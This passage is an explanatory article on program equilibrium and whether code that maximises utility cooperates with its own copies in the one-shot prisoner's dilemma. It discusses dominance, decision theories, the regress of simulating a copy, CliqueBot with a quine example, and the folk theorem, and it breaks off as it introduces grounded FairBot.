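# Does cooperating with one's own copies in the prisoner's dilemma take more than utility maximisation?

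## What does it mean for a program to play the prisoner's dilemma against its copy?

The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. The name comes from a story in which a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and offers each leniency for confessing. A suspect who stays silent is cooperating with the accomplice, and one who confesses is defecting.

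A computer program, unlike a person, can play the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Two runs of the same program on the same input will do the same thing. If the program cooperates, its copy will too, so it seems that a program built to get a high payoff should cooperate. Yet the textbook method for maximising a payoff leads it to defect.

### The payoff table

Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, used the payoffs below. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff, and the second is the column player's.

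| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Row defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 2 for cooperating and 3 for defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. A *best response* is the action with the highest payoff against a given behaviour of the other player, and here defection is the best response to both of Column's actions. One action *strictly dominates* another when it has a higher payoff against everything the opponent might do, so defection strictly dominates cooperation.

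Defecting earns Row one unit more than cooperating in each column, and the margin is the same if Column chooses at random. If Column cooperates with probability q, Row can expect 2q from cooperating and 3q + (1 − q) = 1 + 2q from defecting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Row can reason this way knowing only Row's own payoffs, without assuming anything about whether Column is rational.

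A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of choices from which neither player could gain by switching alone. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could move from 2 to 3 by defecting. Nor is either outcome in which only one player cooperates, because the cooperator could move from 0 to 1 by defecting. That leaves mutual defection, where a player who switches drops from 1 to 0. Random choices add no further equilibria, because defecting always yields one unit more than cooperating. Howard mentions a cautious argument for defecting, that it guarantees at least 1 while cooperation may yield nothing, but regards dominance as the most powerful argument. Two players who follow the dominance argument get 1 each, whereas they would get 2 each if both cooperated.

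### One play, and only one's own payoff

The puzzle excludes two familiar routes to cooperation, the first of which is repetition. Players who will meet again can punish a defection later, and Howard notes that cooperation can be a Nash equilibrium when the number of rounds is uncertain. In the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, a program that cooperated first and then copied its opponent's previous move did remarkably well. In a single game between players with no past or future together, that program has no earlier move to copy and no later round in which to punish a defection.

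The other route is altruism. Payoffs in game theory should include everything a player wants, so a player who pities the accomplice in the next cell is no longer in a prisoner's dilemma. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The True Prisoner's Dilemma*, complained that the usual story makes this hard to keep in mind, because people cannot switch off their sympathy on request. His replacement sets humanity, which needs a certain substance to cure a fatal disease, against a machine that values only paperclips and can make them from the same substance. If both sides cooperate, two billion people live and the machine gains two paperclips. If humanity alone defects, three billion live and the machine gains none. If both defect, one billion live and the machine gains one paperclip. These payoffs are the same as those in Howard's table, with humanity's counted in billions of lives and the machine's in paperclips.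 Few readers will sympathise with the machine enough to give up a billion lives for two paperclips, yet both sides still prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

This mistake is easier to make with copies, because two copies seem to want the same thing. Howard worked out what would happen if they did, by crediting each player with the sum of the two payoffs. Mutual cooperation is then worth 4 to each player, cooperation by only one of them 3, and mutual defection 2. Cooperating now yields one unit more whatever the other player does, so the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. But copies can share code and still have different interests. For example, two runs of one trading program could have the same instruction, to enrich the account they trade for, but trade for different accounts. Here, a copy means a second run of the program that collects its own payoff.

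### What changes when the opponent is a copy

A deterministic program's output depends only on its code and its input, so two copies given the same input either both cooperate or both defect. That leaves only two of the four cells in the table possible, the one where each copy gets 2 and the one where each gets 1.

The words "same input" matter. Howard counts any data that a program has stored as part of the program, so a run that has stored data about earlier opponents is no longer a copy of one that has not. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz 2004) allows a program to look up which player it is playing for, and one of its constructions uses this to make identical texts act differently. Copies with this information might therefore end up with one cooperating and the other defecting.

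Copies that randomise with separate coins might also choose differently, but on average randomising gains them nothing. If each independently cooperates with probability p, the expected payoff to each is 2p² + 3p(1 − p) + (1 − p)², which simplifies to 1 + p. This is highest when p is 1, meaning both cooperate for certain.

Howard considers the objection that two copies are effectively one individual, in which case nobody is playing a game. He answers by imagining two programs that share only the subroutine they use for the prisoner's dilemma. They still act alike in this game, as copies would, but it would be odd to call them one individual. He compares them to twins.

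The two runs will match, but this fact about the pair doesn't by itself show that a copy should cooperate. It takes a further step to get a reason for one run to cooperate, and people were arguing about that step well before anyone put it in terms of programs.

### Where the puzzle came from

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed games of this kind in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, which was interested in game theory for its possible uses in nuclear strategy. They seem to have regarded their game as a counterexample to the claim that Nash equilibria are the natural solutions of games. The mathematician Albert Tucker added the story about prisoners to make the idea accessible to an audience of psychologists.

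The argument from similarity came later. Howard traces it to Anatol Rapoport, who suggested in 1966 that two fully rational players in the same position must reach the same conclusion, as two good students do when they work the same sum, so each should cooperate. Rapoport did not pursue the argument. The philosopher Robert Nozick described a prisoner's dilemma between twins in 1969, and Lawrence Davis treated the argument sympathetically in 1977. Lewis (1979) argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that the dilemma between similar players is the same puzzle as Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has already put money in a box or left it empty, based on a forecast of what the chooser will do. Lewis thought it rational to defect however alike the two players are.

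The best-known version is Douglas Hofstadter's. In a 1983 column for *Scientific American*, reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter 1985), he describes a one-shot game among twenty of his friends. Each sent in a single letter, C or D, as a move against all nineteen others. Each pairing paid $5 for defecting against a cooperator, $3 each for mutual cooperation, $1 each for mutual defection and nothing for cooperating with a defector. He told the players to make as much money as possible for themselves and not to think of sharing it. Universal cooperation would have paid everyone $57 and universal defection $19. Hofstadter reasoned that if logic settles the right move, it settles it for everybody, just as two schoolchildren in different states who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39. The only possible outcomes are then all C and all D, and all C pays more. He called players who reason this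 way, and who count on one another to do so, *superrational*.

Fourteen of the friends defected and six cooperated, so the defectors earned $43 each and the cooperators $15 each. This is a weak test of the argument because the friends were not copies of one another, and some cooperated for unrelated reasons. One, for example, did not want to be recorded as a defector in an international journal.

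Howard replaced the human players with programs because he preferred not to wade into what he called "the murky waters of free will, determinism and backwards causation". Just before his paper went to print, he discovered that R. Preston McAfee had reached the same result in an unpublished article of 1984. Using programs also makes the puzzle much less far-fetched. In Filan's 2026 interview, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, the game theorist says that it is hard to tell how similar two people are, even siblings, whereas it is common to have several copies of one computer program.

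### Programs that read each other

Programs also make possible something that human players cannot do, which is to inspect the opponent's way of deciding before acting. Tennenholtz builds on an observation of John von Neumann's from the 1940s, that a computer program is a set of instructions and also a file, which the program itself or any other program can read. In a *program game* the players are the programmers. Programmer 1 submits a program p₁ and programmer 2 submits a program p₂. A computer runs p₁ with the text of p₂ as its input, and p₂ with the text of p₁ as its input. The first run outputs an action, written p₁(p₂), and the second outputs p₂(p₁). The payoffs then come from the ordinary table, which game theorists call the base game:

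U₁(p₁, p₂) = u₁(p₁(p₂), p₂(p₁)), and U₂(p₁, p₂) = u₂(p₁(p₂), p₂(p₁)).

Here u₁ and u₂ are the payoffs in the table and U₁ and U₂ are what the programmers receive for their submissions.

The definition needs a rule for programs that never finish. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) assumes either that all programs halt or that a failure to halt counts as some default action, such as defection. Tennenholtz avoids the problem by using a language without loops. Oesterheld also lets each program read its own source code, which is a convenience because a programmer can always write a program that reproduces its own text.

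A *program equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium in which the choices are programs, so neither programmer would gain by submitting a different one. In symbols, U₁(p₁, p₂) ≥ U₁(q, p₂) and U₂(p₁, p₂) ≥ U₂(p₁, q) for every program q. The two simplest programs are CooperateBot, which always cooperates, and DefectBot, which always defects. A pair of DefectBots is a program equilibrium, because no program gets more than 1 against DefectBot. If both programmers submit CooperateBot, either could get 3 by submitting DefectBot instead, so that pair is not an equilibrium.

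Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, prove that equilibria like mutual defection always carry over from the base game to the program game, but that in the prisoner's dilemma the program game also has other equilibria. For example, CliqueBot cooperates only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. Two copies of CliqueBot form an equilibrium in which both cooperate.

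Defection dominates in the base game, where Row's switch from cooperating to defecting leaves Column's action unchanged. In the program game, p₂ takes p₁ as input, so changing p₁ may also change the opponent's action, p₂(p₁). Against an opponent that cooperates with some programs and defects against others, DefectBot may earn 1 where a different program would have earned 2, so DefectBot does not dominate any other program. The payoff table is the same in both games, so outputting D still pays one unit more than outputting C if p₂(p₁) is held constant.

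Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) suggest in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that the traditional concepts of game theory may fit AI agents less well, because these agents may be able to read one another's source code and game theorists developed the concepts without such mutual transparency in mind.

A program plays against its copy when both programmers submit the same program p. Both runs then compute p(p), and "p cooperates with its copy" means that p(p) = C. CooperateBot meets this weak requirement, but it gets the lowest possible payoff against DefectBot. A program's behaviour towards its copy therefore has to be judged together with its behaviour towards other programs.

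### Three things "utility-maximising" can mean

In this game utility is just the payoff, and maximising it sounds like a single idea. There are at least three.

A program can maximise *against a fixed forecast*. It estimates the probability q that the opponent will cooperate and holds q constant while it compares the expected payoffs of its two actions, which are 2q for cooperating and 1 + 2q for defecting. It then outputs the action with the higher expected payoff. Such a program is a simple utility maximiser.

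A program can also maximise *given what its choice reveals*. Now the forecast may differ from one action to the other. Write P(C′ | C) for the probability that the opponent cooperates given that this program cooperates, P(C′ | D) for the same probability given that it defects, and so on. The expected payoffs are

- for cooperating: 2 × P(C′ | C) + 0 × P(D′ | C)
- for defecting: 3 × P(C′ | D) + 1 × P(D′ | D)

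For a program certain that it faces an exact copy, P(C′ | C) is 1 and P(C′ | D) is 0, so the expected payoff is 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Evidential and causal decision theorists disagree about whether a rational agent may use these conditional probabilities when its action has no influence on the copy's.

Finally, the maximiser may be *the designer*, who chooses a whole program to earn the most against what the other side submits. The program itself need not calculate an expected payoff. Filan makes this point about the earliest cooperating programs, which compare two texts and then act on a hard-coded rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, rules of the form "cooperate if the other would" are more convincing for designing agents than for playing the game oneself. A program carries out its rule, but a player who merely intends to follow one can still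 drop the intention when it is time to choose.

The three can differ for a single program. A program that compares 2q with 1 + 2q and outputs the move with the larger value maximises expected utility given its forecast. Whoever submitted it may still have chosen badly, if another program would have earned 2 from the same opponent. A designer who chose well may even have submitted a program that contains no utilities. Whether cooperation with one's own copies takes more than utility maximisation therefore depends on who or what is maximising, and on what it holds fixed.

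## Why does a simple utility-maximising program defect against its copy?

A simple utility maximiser, which holds its forecast fixed while it compares its two actions, takes only a few lines of pseudocode:

```
simple_maximiser(opponent):
    q = forecast(opponent)         # probability that the opponent cooperates
    value_C = 2*q + 0*(1 - q)      # = 2q
    value_D = 3*q + 1*(1 - q)      # = 1 + 2q
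    if value_C > value_D: return C
    else: return D
```

`value_D` is larger by 1 whatever q is, so the program outputs D. Its copy runs the same code and also outputs D, so each gets 1. The program always makes the same move as DefectBot in this game, so it doesn't need the forecast.

The program would defect even with a perfect forecast. The copy defects whatever it forecasts, so the only correct forecast is q = 0, meaning the copy is certain to defect. The program then compares a payoff of 0 for cooperating with 1 for defecting, and defects. Its forecast is accurate and its action is the best response to that forecast, so by its own standard it has made no mistake. If it forecast q = 1 instead, it and its copy would still defect, making the forecast false.

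Higher stakes don't change the outcome either. *Psychological Twin Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a version in which two people who know that they reason alike sit in separate rooms. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. Defecting adds $1,000 whatever the twin does, so a simple utility maximiser would defect. Its twin would do the same, and each would get $1,000 instead of $1,000,000.

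*Decision Theories*, a series of posts from 2012 on the forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical tournament for programs that can read each other's code. One design, a fuller version of the simple utility maximiser, first tries to deduce its opponent's output. If it succeeds, it plays the best response; otherwise it plays a Nash equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma it defects either way. The design does well in other games. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, it throws paper against an opponent that always throws rock, while the equilibrium strategy would choose at random and only break even on average. But the second post in the series says that defecting against an opponent with identical source code is "clearly a bad idea".

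### Forecasting by simulation

The pseudocode doesn't say how `forecast` works. Since each program can read the other's code, the obvious method is to run the opponent and see what it does:

```
forecast(opponent):
    action = opponent(simple_maximiser)
    if action is C: return 1
    else: return 0
```

Simulating the opponent works against CooperateBot and DefectBot, which return a move immediately. Against a copy, the simulated copy first calls its own `forecast`, which starts a second simulated copy, which starts a third, and so on without end. Each copy can compare payoffs only after the simulation it started has finished, so no copy ever reaches that step.

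The program cannot halt against its copy. If it finished after T steps, those steps would have to include a complete run of the copy, which also takes T steps, and at least one more step to compare the payoffs. T would then have to be at least T + 1, which is impossible for a finite number.

Programs that don't maximise utility can have the same problem. In *Intuitive cooperation*, an informal explanation with the same payoffs, a player called Alice plans to run Bob's algorithm and cooperate if it cooperates. If Bob has the same plan, neither ever gets an answer. In *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014) call simulation a natural-seeming strategy, but look for another because of this regress. Duclaux and colleagues use programs that search for proofs for the same reason. They also require every program in their game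 to halt against every other, which would exclude the simulating maximiser.

Analysing the other program's code instead of simulating it does not guarantee an answer either. *Decision Theories* points out that no program can correctly deduce the output of every other program, which follows from Alan Turing's result on the halting problem. Deduction may fail in particular when two programs are each trying to deduce the other's output. A well-written program therefore has to be able to return "unknown" and carry on.

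In the prisoner's dilemma, a maximiser could avoid the regress by checking for dominance before it simulates anything. It would find that defection gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, and output D immediately. Both copies would therefore defect and still get 1 each.

### Time limits and depth limits

Most programmers would first try to fix this with a time limit. Suppose the program may spend at most 1,000 steps on its simulation, and starting a simulation takes 10 steps. The first simulated copy begins at step 10, the second at step 20, and so on. When the outermost program reaches its limit, the first copy has run for only 990 steps and is still waiting for its own simulation to finish. The copy would have to reach its own 1,000-step limit before choosing an action, so the outermost program runs out of time first. Raising the limit doesn't help, because the copy's limit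 rises too.

The program therefore always runs out of time against its copy. If its fallback is a forecast, it defects whatever the forecast, because the comparison outputs D for every q. If the fallback is instead to cooperate, the program cooperates with its copy, since both run out of time. But it then skips the maximising step, and an opponent can easily exploit it by idling for 1,000 steps and then defecting.

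The other common patch limits the depth of the simulation. The program starts with a counter, set to 3 for example, and passes each simulated copy a counter one lower. A copy whose counter is 0 cooperates without simulating anything. Every run now halts, and the results come back up the chain:

- The copy with counter 0 cooperates.
- The copy with counter 1 forecasts cooperation, compares 2 with 3, and defects.
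- The copy with counter 2 forecasts defection, compares 0 with 1, and defects.
- The program itself, with counter 3, also forecasts defection and defects.

The cooperative default lasts for only one level, because the best response to cooperation is to defect. Both real players start with the counter at 3, so both defect. Starting from a higher number only adds defecting levels.

With a limit of 1, the program simulates a copy with counter 0, which cooperates, so it defects, expecting to get 3. But its real opponent has counter 1 and makes the same calculation, so both defect and get 1. The prediction is wrong because the simulated copy had a different input from the real one and so wasn't strictly a copy. With a limit of 2 or more, the prediction is correct, but the program still gets 1.

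### Two separate faults

The simulating maximiser has two faults. It never halts against its copy, and it outputs the best response to its forecast. The effects of these faults are easy to confuse, so we can separate them by comparing the maximiser with a second program that *matches* its forecast, cooperating if it forecasts cooperation and defecting if it forecasts defection. The table shows what happens when each program plays its own copy, with and without a depth limit.

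| | Best-responds to its forecast | Matches its forecast |
|---|---|---|
| **No depth limit** | Never halts | Never halts |
| **Depth limit, cooperating at the bottom** | Halts; both defect and get 1 | Halts; both cooperate and get 2 |

The original program is in the top left cell. Adding a depth limit moves it down to mutual defection, and replacing the best response with matching moves it right to Alice's endless loop. Only a program with both changes cooperates with its copy. A better way of stopping the regress would not be enough on its own either. Two best-responding programs would still defect if they had a reflective oracle, an idealised device that predicts programs without simulating them.

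Against CooperateBot, a matching program gets 2 when it could have got 3 by defecting, so it is no longer a simple utility maximiser. The fixed depth limit is also a weakness, because an opponent can read the counter. The opponent could cooperate when the counter is below 3, which happens only in a simulation, and defect in the real game, so that the matching program gets nothing. Grounded simulation avoids the counter by giving each level a small random chance of cooperating outright.

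### The fact that the program does not use

The most useful fact about the situation, that the copy's output equals the program's own, appears nowhere in the pseudocode or in the patches.

The program calculates q, the probability that its copy cooperates, once and uses it to evaluate both actions. If q is 1, it compares 2, the payoff for mutual cooperation, with 3, the payoff for defecting against a cooperating copy. If q is 0, it compares 0, the payoff for cooperating with a defecting copy, with 1, the payoff for mutual defection. Defection has the higher payoff in both cases, but the 3 and the 0 belong to outcomes that cannot happen, because the copy makes the same choice as the program. To compare the two possible outcomes, with payoffs of 2 and 1, the program would need to use q = 1 when it evaluates cooperation and q = 0 when it evaluates defection.

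Giving the program the missing fact as an extra input would not make it cooperate. `forecast` could use the fact to reason that the copy will do whatever this program does, that this program always defects, and that q is therefore 0. This reasoning is sound and avoids the regress, but the next lines would still compare 0 with 1.

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) call an agent *decoupled* if it treats its own policy as separate from the world it makes predictions about. In one of their examples, an AI agent faces a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as here and receives conclusive proof that its opponent is a perfect copy. A decoupled agent defects anyway. It may have beliefs about its own policy and about its environment, which includes the other player, but it treats the two as statistically independent.

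Suppose such an agent starts out thinking it equally likely that it is a cooperator or a defector, and thinks the same of its copy. If it took the copying into account, it would give probability 1/2 to both cooperating and 1/2 to both defecting. Because it treats the two as independent, it gives each of the four outcomes 1/4, so half of the total probability goes to outcomes that cannot occur. Meulemans and colleagues measure the link between an agent and its environment by the logarithm of the joint probability divided by the product of the separate ones. Here that is the logarithm of 1/2 ÷ 1/4, or one bit, but a decoupled agent sets it to zero. They also prove that a self-model makes no difference to an optimally planning agent if its beliefs about itself and its environment remain independent.

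Holding the forecast fixed has a respectable basis in causal decision theory, which evaluates an act by its effects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the theory counts only the causal dependence of outcomes on acts, not merely evidential dependence. The two runs exchange no messages once they have started, so neither output causes the other. *Decision Theories* describes its maximiser as an instance of causal decision theory. The program may take into account that its opponent is reasoning about it, but there is "no feedback" from the action it is considering to the action it forecasts.

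Against most opponents, the program is right to treat the other player's move as fixed. Against CooperateBot, which always cooperates, it can get either 2 or 3, so it is right to defect and take the 3. Meulemans and colleagues note that classical game theory generally makes the same assumption, that the other players' policies stay the same when one player considers a change. The assumption is false against a copy, because both outputs come from the same code.

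### Is defection a mistake?

The economist Ken Binmore thinks nothing here needs fixing. In *Why all the fuss?* (2015), he calls the analysis of the prisoner's dilemma trivial and the attempts to refute it fallacious. He recalls that when his mother asked him to suppose that everybody behaved as he did, he silently replied, "I am not everybody; I am just me." In his review of Axelrod's *The Complexity of Cooperation*, he calls Rapoport's argument from similarity the "Symmetry Fallacy".

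This defence is stronger than it may look when applied to programs. Each copy defects, and against a defector, cooperating yields 0 and defecting yields 1. The program is written to output the best response to its forecast, which is D, so the code has no bug.

The defence also covers the programmers' choice of program. A pair of simple utility maximisers that halt is a program equilibrium for the same reason as a pair of DefectBots. Each program defects whatever it faces, so neither programmer can gain by submitting a different one.

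The program can be criticised for its low payoff. LaVictoire and colleagues quote a 1987 passage in which Binmore mocks the "unlucky" bridge expert who usually loses but explains that his play was correct. Binmore was criticising players who assume that everyone else reasons as they do, and he still regarded cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma as irrational. But his joke also fits a program that gets 1 from every game with its copy, although each of its moves can be defended as a best response.

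In the tournament in *Decision Theories*, each programmer wants only to win as much as possible. The field may include exact copies of the programmer's own entry, whose prizes go to somebody else, and the entry cannot detect whether it is the original or a copy. When it plays a copy, any change the programmer makes to the entry also changes its opponent, so the programmer is not choosing a reply to a fixed opponent. An entry that cooperates with its copies earns 2 in each of these games, rather than the 1 it would earn by defecting.

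## Can a program simply check that its opponent is a copy?

The simplest program that cooperates with its copies compares its opponent's text with its own:

```
CliqueBot(opponent):
    if opponent == my_own_source_code: return C
    else: return D
```

When CliqueBot plays a copy, the texts match and both programs return C, so each programmer gets 2. There is no regress, because CliqueBot never runs its opponent and comparing two finite texts always finishes. No opponent can exploit it, because it cooperates only with copies of itself. It gets 3 against CooperateBot and 1 against DefectBot, the most any program could get against either. The name comes from *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) and refers to the clique of identical programs that cooperate with one another.

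### How a program can refer to its own code

A program can easily check that its opponent is a copy if its language has a built-in term for the program's own text, such as MY PROGRAM in the language Tennenholtz uses. Without such a term, a programmer can't just paste the whole program inside itself because, as Rubinstein (1998) points out in *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, a program always has more symbols than any text written within it.

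The standard solution is *quining*, named after the philosopher W. V. Quine. The program stores only part of its text and uses that part twice, once as instructions and once as a quotation. The following English sentence works this way:

> Write this phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write this phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows the instruction writes out the whole sentence again. Here is a working CliqueBot in Python that uses the same method. The variable `opponent` holds the other program's text.

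```
s = 's = %r\nme = s %% s\nmove = "C" if opponent == me else "D"'
me = s % s
move = "C" if opponent == me else "D"
```

The first line stores a template of the program, with `%r` marking a gap. The second line fills the gap with the template itself, in quotation marks, so `me` holds the text of all three lines. The third line compares this text with the opponent's.

Howard printed a 37-line version in BASIC, which consists of 18 lines of instructions, the same 18 lines stored as data, and END. The logician Stephen Kleene had proved that the method is general. For any procedure that takes a program's text as an input, some program carries out that procedure on its own text.

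Howard called his program MIRROR. Rubinstein's book credits it to both Howard and McAfee, who found it independently. Tennenholtz arrived at the same program in 2004 by thinking about software agents on the internet, such as eBay's automatic bidders, and introduced the term "program equilibrium".

### Why neither programmer would switch

Suppose programmer 2 has submitted CliqueBot. If programmer 1 also submits CliqueBot, both programs cooperate and programmer 1 gets 2. If programmer 1 submits any other text, CliqueBot defects, and programmer 1 gets 0 by cooperating or 1 by defecting. Programmer 1 therefore loses at least one unit by switching. The same reasoning applies to programmer 2, so two CliqueBots form a program equilibrium.

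The table shows the program game with only three programs to choose from. The row programmer's payoff comes first.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **DefectBot** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **CliqueBot** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

CliqueBot does at least as well as DefectBot in every column and better in the last. This might not hold once other programs are allowed, because somebody could submit a program that cooperates only with DefectBot.

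Howard imagined a tournament with five DefectBots and five CliqueBots, in which every entry plays the nine others once. Each DefectBot gets 1 from every game, for a total of 9. Each CliqueBot gets 2 from each of its four copies and 1 from each of the five DefectBots, for a total of 13. A single CliqueBot among nine DefectBots would get 9, the same as the others, so it would lose nothing by being the first of its kind. With two CliqueBots and eight DefectBots, each CliqueBot would get 10.

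### Which payoffs program equilibria can reach

Comparing texts can support many other outcomes. In game theory, a *folk theorem* describes the payoffs that equilibria can reach, usually in repeated games, where players can punish a deviation in later rounds. Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem for program games that are played only once. It has two conditions:

- The payoffs must be *feasible*, meaning that the players can get them by each choosing an action, or a random mixture of actions, independently.
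- The payoffs must be *individually rational*, meaning that each player gets at least their *minimax* payoff. This is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold a player who responds as well as possible.

According to the theorem, program equilibria can reach all the payoffs that meet both conditions, and no others.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the minimax payoff is 1, because a player can always defect and the opponent can always defect too. If Row cooperates with probability p and Column with probability q, their expected payoffs are

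- for Row: 1 + 2q − p
- for Column: 1 + 2p − q

Both players' payoffs are at least 1 as long as neither player cooperates more than twice as often as the other. Mutual cooperation meets this condition, but so do some very unequal arrangements. For example, if Row always cooperates and Column cooperates half the time, Row gets 1, the same as from mutual defection, and Column gets 2.5.

To prove that an equilibrium can reach such payoffs, Tennenholtz has both programmers submit the same text. The text lists each player's part in the agreed outcome and, for each player, a punishment that holds them to their minimax payoff. When run, the program checks which player it is playing for and compares the two texts. If they match, it plays its part in the agreed outcome, and otherwise it carries out the other player's punishment. A programmer who submits something else therefore gets at most the minimax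 payoff, which is no better than the agreed one. Conversely, no equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma can give a programmer less than 1, because submitting DefectBot guarantees that much. CliqueBot is the special case in which the agreed action is to cooperate and the punishment is to defect. Rubinstein's book had already stated a version of this result for actions without randomness and left the construction as an exercise.

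Programs that randomise independently cannot reach some attractive outcomes in other games. In one of Rubinstein's examples, the players get 2 and 1 if both choose a, 1 and 2 if both choose b, and nothing if they choose differently. They could average 1.5 each by letting a shared coin toss decide between a and b, but programs with separate random numbers cannot both average 1.5, because they would sometimes choose differently.

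### One extra space

The folk theorem assumes that the programmers have agreed on one text, which they must match character for character. In Filan's interview, Oesterheld gives the example of a programmer who leaves an extra space somewhere. Another might write the rule the other way round, so that the program defects if the texts differ and otherwise cooperates. Both programmers mean to cooperate with anyone who has the same idea, but their programs defect against each other and each gets 1.

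The Python program above is fragile in the same way. Many text editors add a line break to the end of a file when saving it, but the text stored in `me` ends with none. If an editor adds one, the program no longer recognises its own source code, so two exact copies of it defect against each other.

Howard noticed that small changes would produce many types of program, each cooperating only with its own type. If ten programmers entered ten slightly different CliqueBots in his tournament, each would score 9, just as if they had all submitted DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues compare this to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". Programmers who can talk beforehand can agree to use the same text. Oesterheld thinks agreeing is much harder when people write their programs at different times, or when the programs do a lot besides playing this game.

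A looser check might look for a label, such as a particular comment in the opponent's code. Howard compares this to the green-beard effect in biology, in which a gene produces both a visible label and altruism towards anyone else with the label. A mutant with the label but not the altruism can exploit the others, and a programmer can add the comment to a program that defects. CliqueBot is safe from this because its label is the entire program.

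Storing a list of approved programs is safer, but the programmer has to know them in advance and make sure each would cooperate in return. Barasz and colleagues object that this leaves all the relevant reasoning to the programmer.

Ideally the program would ignore the text and check whether the opponent behaves like a CliqueBot. But no program can do this for every opponent, because Rice's theorem rules out a general test for any behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Nakayama (2000), in *Kinship-Recognition and Self-Sacrifice in Prisoners' Dilemma*, partly solved this with a program that recognises a wider family of "kin" by a test that always finishes. Nakayama also proved that such a program cannot be extended to recognise every program that does the same job using the same test.

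### What "robust" means

Researchers call cooperation *robust* if it survives harmless differences of this kind, but they have not agreed on a formal definition. Oesterheld describes robustness as an intuitive notion and recalls that a game theorist at a conference found the lack of a definition strange.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* proposes a requirement that two programs that act the same should be treated the same. CliqueBot fails this requirement. A program that stores CliqueBot's text as data and cooperates only with that text makes the same move as CliqueBot against every opponent. Yet CliqueBot cooperates with its own copy and defects against this program, which gets a payoff of 0. Nakayama calls such a program self-sacrificing, because it cooperates with CliqueBot but defects against its own copy.

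The requirement doesn't settle what should happen between two differently worded CliqueBots, though. Filan points out that they don't act the same, because each cooperates with a different text. The requirement also doesn't settle how to treat an opponent that cooperates 95% of the time. Oesterheld thinks the right response to small deviations probably depends on the game. Programs that simulate their opponents, or prove things about them, are more robust in the intuitive sense because they respond to what the opponent does, regardless of how its code is written.

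### Who is maximising?

CliqueBot's code does not contain or calculate any payoffs. If the payoff for mutual cooperation fell from 2 to 0.5, two CliqueBots would still cooperate, although both would do better by defecting.

Rubinstein distinguishes rationality in choosing an action from rationality in choosing a machine. When CliqueBot plays its copy, it cooperates, although the best response to the copy's cooperation is to defect and get 3. CliqueBot is therefore not a simple utility maximiser. But a programmer who expects to face CliqueBot maximises utility by submitting CliqueBot, because the programmer takes the opponent's program as fixed, not its action.

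A programmer who expects different opponents may do better with a program other than CliqueBot. Howard describes a program that runs on a fast computer, predicts what slower programs will do and makes the same move. CliqueBot defects against it and gets 1, whereas a program that cooperated would get 2.

Howard regarded his program as essentially a version of Rapoport's argument that similar players will choose alike, but another of his examples suggests otherwise. He notes that one could write two programs, P and Q, that recognise and cooperate with each other but do not recognise themselves. If they defect against everything else, P and Q are as stable a pair as two CliqueBots, although their texts differ and each defects against its own copy. The matching texts of two CliqueBots therefore seem to work more like a password than a reason to cooperate.

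### Is this still the prisoner's dilemma?

A natural objection is that programs that read each other are playing a different game, in which defection is no longer dominant. Showing that cooperation is an equilibrium of that game does not show that it is rational in the prisoner's dilemma.

In *Why do people cooperate?*, Binmore (2006) makes a related objection to theories of human cooperation. He rejects the idea that people can reliably signal how they are disposed to act, which he calls the "Transparent Disposition Fallacy", and remarks that newspapers are full of reports of successful deceit.

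The objection is formally correct, and CliqueBot does not refute the dominance argument. CliqueBot changes what the players can commit to, although neither program has access to the other's move before making its own.

Commitments of this kind also exist outside game theory. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives as examples legal contracts, in which each side's promise depends on the other's, and shops that promise to match competitors' prices. Oesterheld imagines a charity that publishes the source code of the AI system that manages its donations, so other charities can inspect it before deciding what to do. For interactions like these, the program game is the more accurate model.

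Howard credits Binmore with the idea of studying players who have their Gödel numbers, which encode their programs, written on their foreheads. Binmore's doubts about reading people's dispositions apply less to programs, whose instructions can be inspected. But each player still has to know that the opponent's published program is the one that will run. Otherwise a programmer could publish CliqueBot, run DefectBot, and score 3 against anyone who submitted a real CliqueBot.

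## How can two programs simulate each other and still halt?

A program that runs its opponent and copies the result never halts against its own copy. A fixed depth limit makes it halt, but an opponent can exploit it by reading the counter. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, replaced the counter with chance:

```
grounded_fairbot(opponent):
    with probability ε: return C
    return opponent(grounded_fairbot)
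```

The programmer chooses a small probability ε (epsilon), such as 0.05. Grounded FairBot cooperates outright with probability ε. Otherwise it runs the opponent and returns whatever the opponent returns. The simulated opponent receives grounded FairBot's code as its input, exactly as in the real game, so there is no counter to read.

### A run against a copy

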